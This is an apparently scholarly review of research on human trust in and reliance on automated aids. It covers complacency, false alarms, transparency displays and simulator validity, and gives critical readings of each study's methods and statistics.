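In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let operators hand control of the pump to either an automatic controller or a supposed human partner. The simulation used the same controller for both, so only the operators' beliefs differed. Trust predicted delegation in both cases, but more strongly for the machine. When operators believed they had a human partner, their choice also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner.

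### Steady automation and missed failures

If operators watch automation less as they come to trust it, a long run of steady performance should leave them unprepared for a failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this with the MATB in *Performance consequences of automation-induced complacency* (1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the system, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The automation's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

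After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability had become much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of them, compared with about four-fifths for people whose automation varied in reliability. The changes in reliability probably gave people a reason to keep checking. A good record cannot fully explain the difference, because the constant conditions included low reliability as well as high.

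In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This result favours the theory that people neglect an automated gauge because other work competes for their attention. It also limits the conclusions we can draw from single-task monitoring experiments, since this neglect may not appear in them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, accordingly list workload, along with the automation's reliability and consistency, among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

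Moray later objected to the word "complacency". A person with three jobs cannot look at every gauge all the time, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call her complacent, an experimenter must work out how often she ought to look and show that she looked less often. A count of missed failures shows only that the person and machine together performed badly, though that is what a designer most needs to know. The count can't be used to estimate how badly a flight crew would perform, because even the "reliable" automation in the MATB failed far more often than a certified autopilot.

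### False alarms and misses

A warning system's reliability combines two kinds of error, false alarms and missed faults. Suppose a fault is present in 100 of 10,000 checks, and the system detects 95% of faults and sounds falsely in 5% of the other checks. It is right in 95% of all checks, but it gives 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are true. When it stays silent, it misses a fault in only 5 of 9,410 checks. An operator who ignores many of the alarms and relaxes when the system is silent may therefore be using it sensibly.

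A designer can make the system less sensitive. If it then detects 70% of faults and gives false alarms in 0.5% of checks where there is no fault, about 59% of its alarms are true and its overall reliability rises to 99%, but it misses 30 faults instead of 5. An experimenter who varies only "reliability" may therefore be changing false alarms, misses or both, and operators have reason to respond differently to each.

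If Meyer's distinction holds, false alarms should reduce operators' compliance with alarms, and misses should reduce their reliance on the aid's silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether these effects are separate in *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), in which 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that missed faults appeared to affect only reliance, as predicted. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and did more harm to overall performance. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts operators and shows them that the aid is poor, whereas they may never notice a miss. The asymmetry might shrink, or reverse, in work where each miss has an obvious and serious result.

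What people hear about an automated system can also change how they respond to it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment with 70 people and a target-recognition aid. The group told which way the aid tended to err trusted it more, although this difference accounted for only about 6% of the variance in trust. Trust did not differ detectably between a version of the aid with few false alarms and one with many. A trust questionnaire may therefore miss a difference in false alarms that would affect behaviour.

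### Trust from one trial to the next

Faults were rare in the milk plant, so researchers could observe only a few losses of trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave each of 75 people 40 chances to see an aid succeed or fail. Participants studied 150 pictures and later said which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether they were right. Then they rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

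| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust two to four times as much as right advice raised it. Changes in trust also depended on whether people's own answers were right, which has no bearing on how good the aid is. Trust fell less after wrong advice if people had ignored it and answered correctly (−3.7) than if they had followed it and made an error (−5.0). Right advice raised trust more when their own first answer had been wrong.

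The amount that trust changed after each success or failure did not depend detectably on the aid's overall reliability. A less reliable aid ended with less trust because it failed more often. As a rough illustration, suppose that each success adds 1.5 points and each failure removes 4.3. Trust then rises if the aid is right more than about 74% of the time and falls if it is right less often. Final trust ratings fit this pattern, averaging 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The changes cannot stay the same size indefinitely, because trust would eventually reach the end of the scale.

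The apparent size of the effect depended on the measure. The best and worst aids were 25 points apart on the single rating after the last trial, but 14 points apart on the longer checklist by Jian and colleagues, which the same people filled in afterwards.

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, 15 of the 75 participants controlled the laboratory's computer from home. Yang and colleagues noticed no systematic difference between them and the 60 who came in person, except that the remote participants took nearly 14 minutes to complete the 40 trials and the others took 9, probably because of internet delays. This is mildly reassuring for online research, but participants were not randomly assigned to take part remotely or in person, and a comparison between groups of these sizes has 80% power only for differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

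The aids in that experiment did not change in reliability. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of an aid improving or deteriorating. In an online task, people saw a grid of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and judged which colour was more common, with a recommendation from an aid. The colours were split 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

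Trust in the deteriorating aid started high and fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid also fell, even as its reliability rose to 100%. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that began at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable, and suggest a minimum of about 70%. That figure comes from an earlier synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, who found that aids below roughly that level did not help performance.

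The results support the general advice better than the exact threshold. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70% group separately instead of assigning participants at random, and in the first block that group trusted its aid less than the other group trusted an aid that was no better than chance. Participants also received no feedback, so anyone who could barely tell blue from orange in the grid had little way to discover that the aid had improved. Consistent with this explanation, trust followed reliability more closely in people who rated themselves more confident in their own judgement. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, likewise found that people's observations of a robot's changing reliability differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict. Operators who learn the outcome of each decision might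 come to trust an improving aid.

Accuracy and trust changed differently. People whose aid improved from 50% made more correct decisions in the later blocks while reporting less trust in it, so they must have been using its advice at least some of the time. Those whose aid began at 70% trusted it more as it improved, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% even when the aid was perfect, so they were still rejecting good advice. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, a thesis from Eindhoven, also found that trust and reliance changed differently over time, and that early experiences could anchor behaviour after the system had changed.

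### Seventeen army aviators

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators averaged 39 years of age and about 2,200 flight hours, and all but one were men. Each completed four MATB trials of about five minutes. Automation was available for all four tasks and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

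Aviators could switch the automation on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when performance slipped, which they call compliance. They define reliance as the time the automation was engaged. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation before the trials and the checklist by Jian and colleagues after each trial.

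Neither reliability nor the order of easy and hard periods had a detectable effect on how much the aviators used the automation. Aviators with a higher propensity to trust gave higher ratings on the checklist, but neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. MATB scores rose by about one point for every ten-percentage-point increase in the time automation was engaged, while workload ratings did not change detectably. Ranes and colleagues suggest that using the automation did not feel easier because the aviators kept monitoring it.

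The task did predict use. Across 68 trials, the 17 aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload predicted compliance, with an average rating of 21 when aviators followed a prompt and 16 when they did not. Delegation was also more strongly associated with time on automation than compliance was. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that operators value control over the choice. But a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, which may leave less of the trial for the automation to run, so the timing of prompts could produce the same result.

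Ranes and colleagues suggest that they found no effect of reliability because the aviators treated 70% and 90% as equally "good enough". That would be sensible if an aviator with four simultaneous tasks did worse by hand than the less reliable automation. Or the aviators may not have noticed the difference. Chance can hide even a large difference in a short test. Over ten yes-or-no decisions, an aid that is 70% reliable does at least as well as one that is 90% reliable about one time in five. The difference in the MATB was subtler still, because the programmers approximated each level by adjusting how fast and how closely the automation responded. Ranes and colleagues report no manipulation check, so it is unclear from their results whether the aviators noticed the difference.

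A third possibility is that reliability did affect use, but too little for a study of 17 people to detect. Suppose the change in an aviator's use of automation between the two conditions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 17 aviators, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would extend about 10 points either way, so an observed change of zero would be compatible with a true rise or fall of up to 10 points. The average change would have to be at least about 14 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 64 aviators.

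The questionnaire results are even less certain, because they depend mainly on comparing one aviator with another. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.3, about what Jieun Lee found, a simple test with 17 people would miss it about four times in five. The correlation would have to be above 0.6 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Such a null result can rule out large effects. If aviators had used the automation heavily at 90% and abandoned it at 70%, the experiment would very probably have shown it, just as it showed the large differences between tasks. To claim that reliability makes no practical difference, researchers would have to say beforehand how small a change they would ignore, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit, which a p-value above 0.05 does not establish.

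### The gap between stated trust and behaviour

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) provides more evidence on the questionnaires than this study of 17 people can. It reviewed the correlations between trust and reliance (which it calls dependence) reported in earlier experiments. Across people, the average correlation was low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance did. The aviators' results agree with the first finding. They do not contradict the second, since an effect on reliance half the size of the effect on trust is harder to detect.

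This need not conflict with the strong relationship in the early pasteurisation experiments. Lee and Moray followed the same operators through faults that changed their trust sharply, whereas a correlation across people measures whether those with higher trust ratings use automation more. Two operators may both switch to manual control when their trust falls, even though one always gives higher ratings than the other. Differences in self-confidence, workload and habit then obscure the link between trust and use when researchers compare the operators.

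A recent attempt to infer trust from behaviour and bodily signals has a similar limit. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people check a simulated system's reports of troop movements, which were right 67% or 84% of the time. Their model used heart, skin, breathing, brain, eye and button-press data, plus background questionnaires, and predicted 64% of the variance in trust ratings on trials not used to fit it. But those trials came from the same 12 people, and Rindfuss and colleagues leave testing the model on new people to future work.

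Part of the gap between ratings and behavior may come from asking about the automation as a whole. The army aviators gave one set of checklist answers for all of it, yet they delegated resource management more than twice as often as system monitoring, a difference that a single score cannot explain. If Ranes and colleagues had asked about trust and self-confidence separately for each of the four tasks, as Lee and Moray did for each part of the milk plant, the ratings might have predicted more of what the aviators did.

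## What have simple simulations shown about transparency?

An operator who knows that an aid is right 90% of the time does not know whether its current recommendation is right. A display that shows how the aid reached its answer might help her find a mistake. At the University of Western Australia, Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore, Isabella Gegoff and others have tested this idea in a series of experiments with uncrewed vehicles. More transparent displays usually led people to accept more good advice but did little to help them reject bad advice. Other laboratories found no benefit from some forms of transparency, and one reported that transparency increased workload.

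### Choosing between two vehicles

In each trial of the Australian task, the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. A map shows each vehicle's route, travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower figures are better for all three measures, but their importance varies between trials. For example, travel time might count for 20% and the other two for 40% each. Symbols mark storms and other conditions that change these figures, but only those on a vehicle's route matter. A program called the Recommender weighs all this and proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant chooses a plan and then learns whether she was right and whether the Recommender was.

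The researchers based their displays loosely on a model by Chen and colleagues (2014), which divides transparency into what the automation proposes, its reasons, and the outcomes it projects. They have used three levels:

- Low: a table with larger rows for the capabilities that count for more.
- Medium: the table also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability, and a graph shows the Recommender's final scores.
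- High: the graph also shows which conditions the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each.

Suppose a vehicle needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and a storm will add 14, but the Recommender adds only 10. The medium display shows a total of 30 minutes, so the participant has to add 20 and 14 herself to discover the error. The high display also shows the 10, which she can compare directly with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender had left out the storm, the storm's symbol would be missing from the graph. The Recommender makes only these two kinds of error, and the high display exposes both. The same display would not reveal an error that a real aid made because nobody had reported a storm.

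Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared the medium and high displays in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They randomly assigned 193 students and members of the public to four groups. Each group used one of the two displays with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Each person completed 120 trials, with up to 60 seconds per trial.

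Because the Recommender could make a small error and still choose the better vehicle, participants also had to say whether its information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when a participant accepted a correct Plan A and judged the information correctly. A correct rejection required only choosing Plan B when Plan A was wrong.

People with the high-transparency display chose Plan A on 94% of the trials on which it was correct, compared with 88% for those with the medium-transparency display. They took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0, and rated their workload slightly lower (53 out of 100, compared with 58). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that the display saved time because it used symbols and graphs, whereas earlier experiments had mostly explained the aid's reasoning in text.

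The hit rate was lower for the 65% reliable aid than for the 90% one with the medium-transparency display, but there was no detectable difference with the high-transparency one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency prevented the disuse that a poor aid usually provokes. But they also didn't count a hit when someone accepted the right vehicle without noticing a harmless error in the graph. The less reliable aid probably gave people more chances to make this mistake, because it gave inaccurate information on 42 trials, compared with 12 for the more reliable aid. Some of the apparent disuse may therefore come from people who accepted good advice but misjudged the information behind it.

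Transparency did not detectably help people reject wrong advice. When the aid was 90% reliable, they correctly rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the high-transparency display and 67% with the medium one. When the aid was 65% reliable, they rejected 76% with the high-transparency display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people scrutinised the explanation less when they knew the aid was good. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants had ignored the extra information or failed to understand it.

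Trust depended on reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. Transparency had no detectable effect on trust, although people with the high-transparency display made faster decisions and found the system easier to use.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared the low- and high-transparency displays, which is a stronger contrast. Each of the 131 students completed 100 trials with each display, and the aid was 75% reliable throughout. This time, accepting a correct Plan A counted as a hit. The hit rate again rose with transparency, while the correct rejection rate did not change detectably. Participants also decided faster and reported less workload with the high-transparency display.

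Trust rose in this experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe the rise as consistent with the findings of Gegoff and colleagues, who had found no effect. The two results are still compatible. In the later experiment, each person rated both displays and could compare them, and the displays differed more than in the earlier one. The rise was also small, about a third of a standard deviation among participants who saw no information about the aid's confidence. The earlier experiment compared separate groups and had about a one in three chance of missing a difference of that size.

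To separate discrimination from a general tendency to agree, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft used two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong ones she accepts, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that she distinguishes good advice from bad more successfully, and a more negative *c* means that she is more inclined to agree. (This *d′* is unrelated to the effect size *d*.) With the high display, participants discriminated better and were also more inclined to agree. Some invented figures show how both can happen.

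| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* | *c* | Right decisions with a 75% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent display | 80% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 75% |
| Better discrimination, more inclined to agree | 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 82.5% |
| Better discrimination, no more inclined to agree | 86% | 68% | 1.53 | −0.29 | 81% |

The second row resembles the experimental result, in which people got better at telling good advice from bad, but the only effect was that they accepted more of the good advice. When the aid is right three times out of four, the second row gives slightly more correct decisions than the third, but it is the worse outcome if accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

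Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, also found that greater transparency made participants better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to agree with advice overall. In 2021, however, Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency in another vehicle task made participants more inclined to agree, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell good advice from bad.

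Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told about half of their participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The labels were "somewhat" and "highly" confident, which participants had been told meant 60% and 90%. The labels had no overall effect on any measure and did not change the effect of transparency on accuracy. Participants who saw them did take longer when the aid was only somewhat confident, and they rejected more of its recommendations, both right and wrong, but they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

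Advice labelled 60% or 90% is more likely to be right than wrong, so neither label gives someone who can't judge the two plans herself a reason to reject it. Participants could still have used the labels to decide when to check more carefully, but the extra time they spent did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about icing in flight. Their aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could gain by doing the opposite of what it advised.

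In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not help them use advice more accurately or add to the benefits of transparency. The more transparent display again improved accuracy, decision time, workload, usability and trust. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much to see, but this made them no more accurate than a fixed display did.

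Extra information can also help by making the choice easier, even if it doesn't explain a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment that separated this effect from the effect of explaining a recommendation by showing the information with or without one. People examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their performance only when they had one. This suggests that they benefited from being able to compare the aid's recommendation with how the aid reached it.

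### Confidence estimates in a ship-collision task

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested transparency in a simple simulation of ship navigation. Students used their own computers to steer a ship away from an approaching vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended a turn to the left or right, or no change of course, and the students had eight seconds to decide. They had already learned that the rules of navigation generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

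In the first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that Caskade took these rules into account. The students followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in an earlier study of a version that did not consider the rules. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the explanation, but they had also changed the aid's calculations and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. They also give the earlier rate of compliance with recommendations to turn left as 48% in one place and 63% in another, so it is unclear whether the new rate of 61% was an increase.

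In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation, and the other half saw only the recommendation. The confidence estimate made no detectable difference to compliance, trust or the distance at which the ships passed. Average compliance was 75% with the estimate and 72% without it. When Caskade was wrong, students with the estimate followed it 61% of the time and those without it 51%, but chance could easily explain the gap. With about 28 students in each group, an effect had to be roughly 0.75 standard deviations or larger for the experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

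The estimates also did little to help students decide when to follow the advice. Caskade showed 65% to 69% confidence on the hardest problems, where it was right 59% of the time, and 75% to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. The estimates ranked the problems correctly but greatly understated the differences in accuracy between them. As in the vehicle task, every estimate was above 50%, so none gave students who could not judge the situation themselves a reason to reject the advice.

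Students already relied on the aid less as problems got harder, following 81% of its recommendations on the easiest problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, and infer that the aid's visible errors reduced trust. Students may have rejected its advice too often. They followed about 75% of correct turn recommendations and 57% of wrong ones. Even if they always made the right turn after rejecting a wrong recommendation, they would have chosen correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the aid.

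Across students, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 with the confidence estimate and 0.67 without it. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively weak because trust accounts for only 20% to 45% of the variation in compliance, but they are higher than the average that Patton and Wickens found in earlier experiments. One possible reason is that students rated their trust once, at the end, and may have based the rating partly on how often they remembered following the advice.

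### Transparency with four tasks at once

Participants in the vehicle and ship tasks had one decision to make at a time. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency with the MATB at the US Army laboratory that had earlier studied 17 aviators. The 24 aviators in this study, 23 of them men, had an average of about 2,590 flight hours, and each completed four ten-minute sessions.

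The adaptive automation was designed to take over tasks when the operator's workload was too high and return them when it was too low. Vogl and colleagues estimated workload with a computer model called IMPRINT, because nobody can yet estimate it reliably from bodily signals during a task. The model gives a score to each of the 192 possible combinations of task demands. The automation's performance stayed at about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking.

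Each aviator used every combination of two displays and two ways of transferring control. The opaque display had only the automation switches. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the program would act. The panel also let aviators alter, to some extent, how the program made its decisions, so the two displays differed in control as well as information. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoff, the program transferred the task and the aviator could not overrule it.

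Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload, including ratings, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. They report that the transparent display raised workload (*p* = 0.002), while handoff method had no detectable overall effect. Transparency had a reliable effect on only two of the ten measures individually, system monitoring and a measure of how efficiently aviators handled several tasks. The aviators' ratings of their own workload did not detectably differ.

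The averages for those two measures contradict the conclusion. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher values meant more workload. The table below shows the scores with their original signs.

| Average in each condition | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
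| System monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of time on automation | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display harmed multitasking and system monitoring, but both scores were higher with it. The discrepancy may come from their use of principal components analysis, which condenses correlated measures into a few new scores. The sign of such a score is arbitrary, so researchers have to check it against the original measures to learn whether a high value means more or less workload. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment shows that the display changed how aviators performed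 but gives no good evidence that it made their work harder.

The report is also inconsistent about situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening around her. Researchers commonly divide it into perceiving the current state, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Vogl and colleagues stopped the simulation at intervals and asked questions about each. In their summary, they write that the opaque display was better for both comprehension and projection. In a later table, they associate transparency with better projection, and in the conclusion they say first that transparency supports projection and then that opacity does. On average, comprehension was better with the opaque display, and projection was much better with the transparent one. Projection was highest, at 0.72, when transparency was combined with forced handoff, which Vogl and colleagues describe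 as the worst combination for awareness.

They also found much better comprehension with voluntary handoff, and in this case the averages support the finding. But one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had turned on the automation herself would obviously find this easier to answer, so a correct answer may say little about how well she understood the rest of the situation. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying.

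Vogl and colleagues conclude that trust depended mainly on handoff method. Their combined trust score differed between voluntary and forced handoff (*p* = 0.002) but not detectably between displays (*p* = 0.098). Of the separate measures, which included a trust questionnaire, handoff method reliably affected only how much aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking under forced handoff as distrust, but aviators may have been checking whether they or the program had control. They may also have looked less under voluntary handoff because they could choose to automate a task when it needed little watching.

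Time on automation is an even poorer measure of trust in this experiment. Under forced handoff, aviators could not switch automation on or off, so the time it ran depended on the program's thresholds rather than their willingness to use it. Vogl and colleagues write that forced handoff inflated reliance by design, but automation ran for about 10% of the time with forced handoff and 12% with voluntary handoff, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.475). Forced handoff raises measured reliance only if the program turns automation on more than operators would.

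Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default for army aviation. However, the transparent panel may not have made the automation easier to understand. On the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a questionnaire, aviators rated their understanding of the system at about 5.1 out of 7 with the opaque display and 5.0 with the transparent one.

### Why the results differ

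Reviews of transparency are mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, is a systematic review of experiments in safety-critical work. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, call the gain in accuracy large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion, so its size is unclear from their account.

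Rajabiyazdi, who wrote a 2023 University of Toronto thesis on transparency, was more cautious. In one meta-analysis of ten studies, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. There may still be a benefit that is too small or too variable for ten studies to establish. An average is also of limited use when "transparency" can mean a full set of calculations, a percentage or a panel of workload thresholds.

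Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the displays showed. In the vehicle task, the high display gave people the intermediate figures they needed to check a recommendation. Caskade's percentage showed that some recommendations were more doubtful than others, but not what might be wrong with any of them. The MATB panel gave the program's reasons for taking over or returning a task. That could help an aviator anticipate a handoff, but it did not show which radio frequency to set or whether the automation had set the wrong one.

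The timing of information also matters. Participants in the vehicle task could see the explanation while they decided, and the situation did not change. An explanation given in advance, like the one in Pharmer's first experiment, takes no time away from the task but cannot reveal an error in a particular recommendation. The MATB panel stayed on the screen throughout, while the tasks beside it kept changing. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that research on transparency has focused on single decisions made from a fixed set of evidence. It studies a task in which participants watch ships move and gradually work out which one is hostile. The operator also has to decide when she has seen enough, and experiments with fixed evidence cannot show whether an explanation helps with that decision.

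People doing several tasks at once have less time to read explanations, so the same display could help in the vehicle task and hinder in the MATB. Reading explanations can take effort even in a simple task. Harbarth, Bodemer and Schnaubert gave 90 people traffic-route problems and an AI system that either explained its recommendations or did not. The explanations reduced the system's potential to ease workload and encouraged complacent behaviour.

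But multitasking alone does not prevent people from benefiting from transparency. In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft had people do the vehicle task alongside other work. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that greater transparency still improved how accurately people used advice and did not increase their workload. When the vehicle task was their only work, transparency had also made people faster and raised their trust, but it did neither here. The vehicle display helped with the decision itself and the MATB panel did not, so comparing the two experiments cannot show how much the number of tasks matters. A clearer test would give both kinds of display to people doing the same four tasks.

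## Do people respond to a simulated system as they do to a real one?

Almost all the findings so far come from simulations. To learn whether people respond to real equipment the same way, researchers have to compare responses to both. Few have done this for trust, and most of those used robots or cars. Their samples are often small, and the real and simulated conditions usually differ in more than realism. Driving researchers have compared simulators with real roads for much longer, and they supplied the usual terms for judging how well the two agree.

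### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has relative validity if an effect goes in the same direction as in reality, and absolute validity if it is also the same size. Suppose drivers in a simulator leave an automated system on 80% of the time when it is reliable and 60% of the time when it often fails. A road test might give any of three results.

| | Reliable system | Unreliable system | Effect of reliability | Simulator's validity |
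|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 80% | 60% | 20 points | |
| Road, result 1 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | Absolute |
| Road, result 2 | 70% | 65% | 5 points | Relative only |
| Road, result 3 | 65% | 70% | −5 points | Neither |

In result 1, drivers use the automation less on the road than in the simulator, but the effect of reliability is the same size in both. Czaban (2025), in *Driving Simulators in User-Centered Research*, defines absolute validity more strictly, requiring the values themselves to match. A designer choosing between two displays may need only relative validity, but one who has to know what share of drivers will miss a fault also needs the values to match.

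In an early comparison of a simulator with an instrumented car, Blaauw (1982) found good absolute validity for speed control but only relative validity for steering, because drivers felt no sideways motion in the simulator. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports absolute validity for route choice in mid-level simulators, but only relative validity for speed and steering. The findings on speed differ, which suggests that a particular simulator can be certified as valid only for particular measures. According to the review chapter *Simulator Validity*, behaviour in simulators approximates but does not exactly replicate behaviour on the road.

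Average results can also agree when individual results do not. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, thirty experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and drove two simulators. The two simulators gave much the same results, but performance in them had little relation to performance on the road. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence that either matches reality.

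### Live, virtual and filmed robots

In *Fidelity & Validity In Robotic Simulation*, Schafer, Sanders and colleagues (2015) asked the same people to rate their trust in a live robot and in a simulation of it built with an engine called RIVET. Each version performed reliably in one scenario and unreliably in another. Ratings of the live and simulated robots correlated strongly in both scenarios, and the researchers concluded that RIVET was a valid model for studying trust in robots.

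As with correlations between trust and reliability, a strong correlation between trust in the simulated robot and trust in the live one does not show that people trust the two equally. If every participant trusted the simulated robot 20 points less than the live one, the correlation would still be perfect.

Strong correlations also do not show that an effect is the same size in both settings, as absolute validity requires. Suppose three people rate their trust in a reliable robot at 70, 80 and 90 in both settings. They rate an unreliable robot at 30, 40 and 50 when it is live, but at 65, 75 and 85 when it is simulated. The live and simulated ratings correlate perfectly for each robot, yet unreliability lowers average trust by 40 points in the live setting and only 5 in the simulation. Correlations like these can arise because some people give high ratings to everything. To show that a simulation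 is valid for trust, researchers need to compare the average ratings, and above all the drop in trust that unreliability causes in each setting.

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared averages across four conditions, with 40 people in each. One group walked through a laboratory with a real wheeled robot, and another used a keyboard to move a figure through a simulated copy of the room. The other two groups watched recordings of those sessions. Everyone first followed the robot along a set path and then let it guide them to four pictures, in which they counted objects. The table gives the averages that differed detectably between the real and simulated environments.

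| Rating | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence, path task (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.55 |
| Robot's ability to read people, path task (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.56 |
| Robot's ability to read people, picture task (1–5) | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.45 | 3.15 |
| Effort (1–7) | 2.51 | 3.18 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.68 | 2.21 |

People found the simulated robot less competent but better at reading people's feelings and intentions. Tsoi and colleagues call the difference in competence very small, with an effect size *d* of 0.16, but their test statistic implies about 0.33, close to the effects they report for the other ratings.

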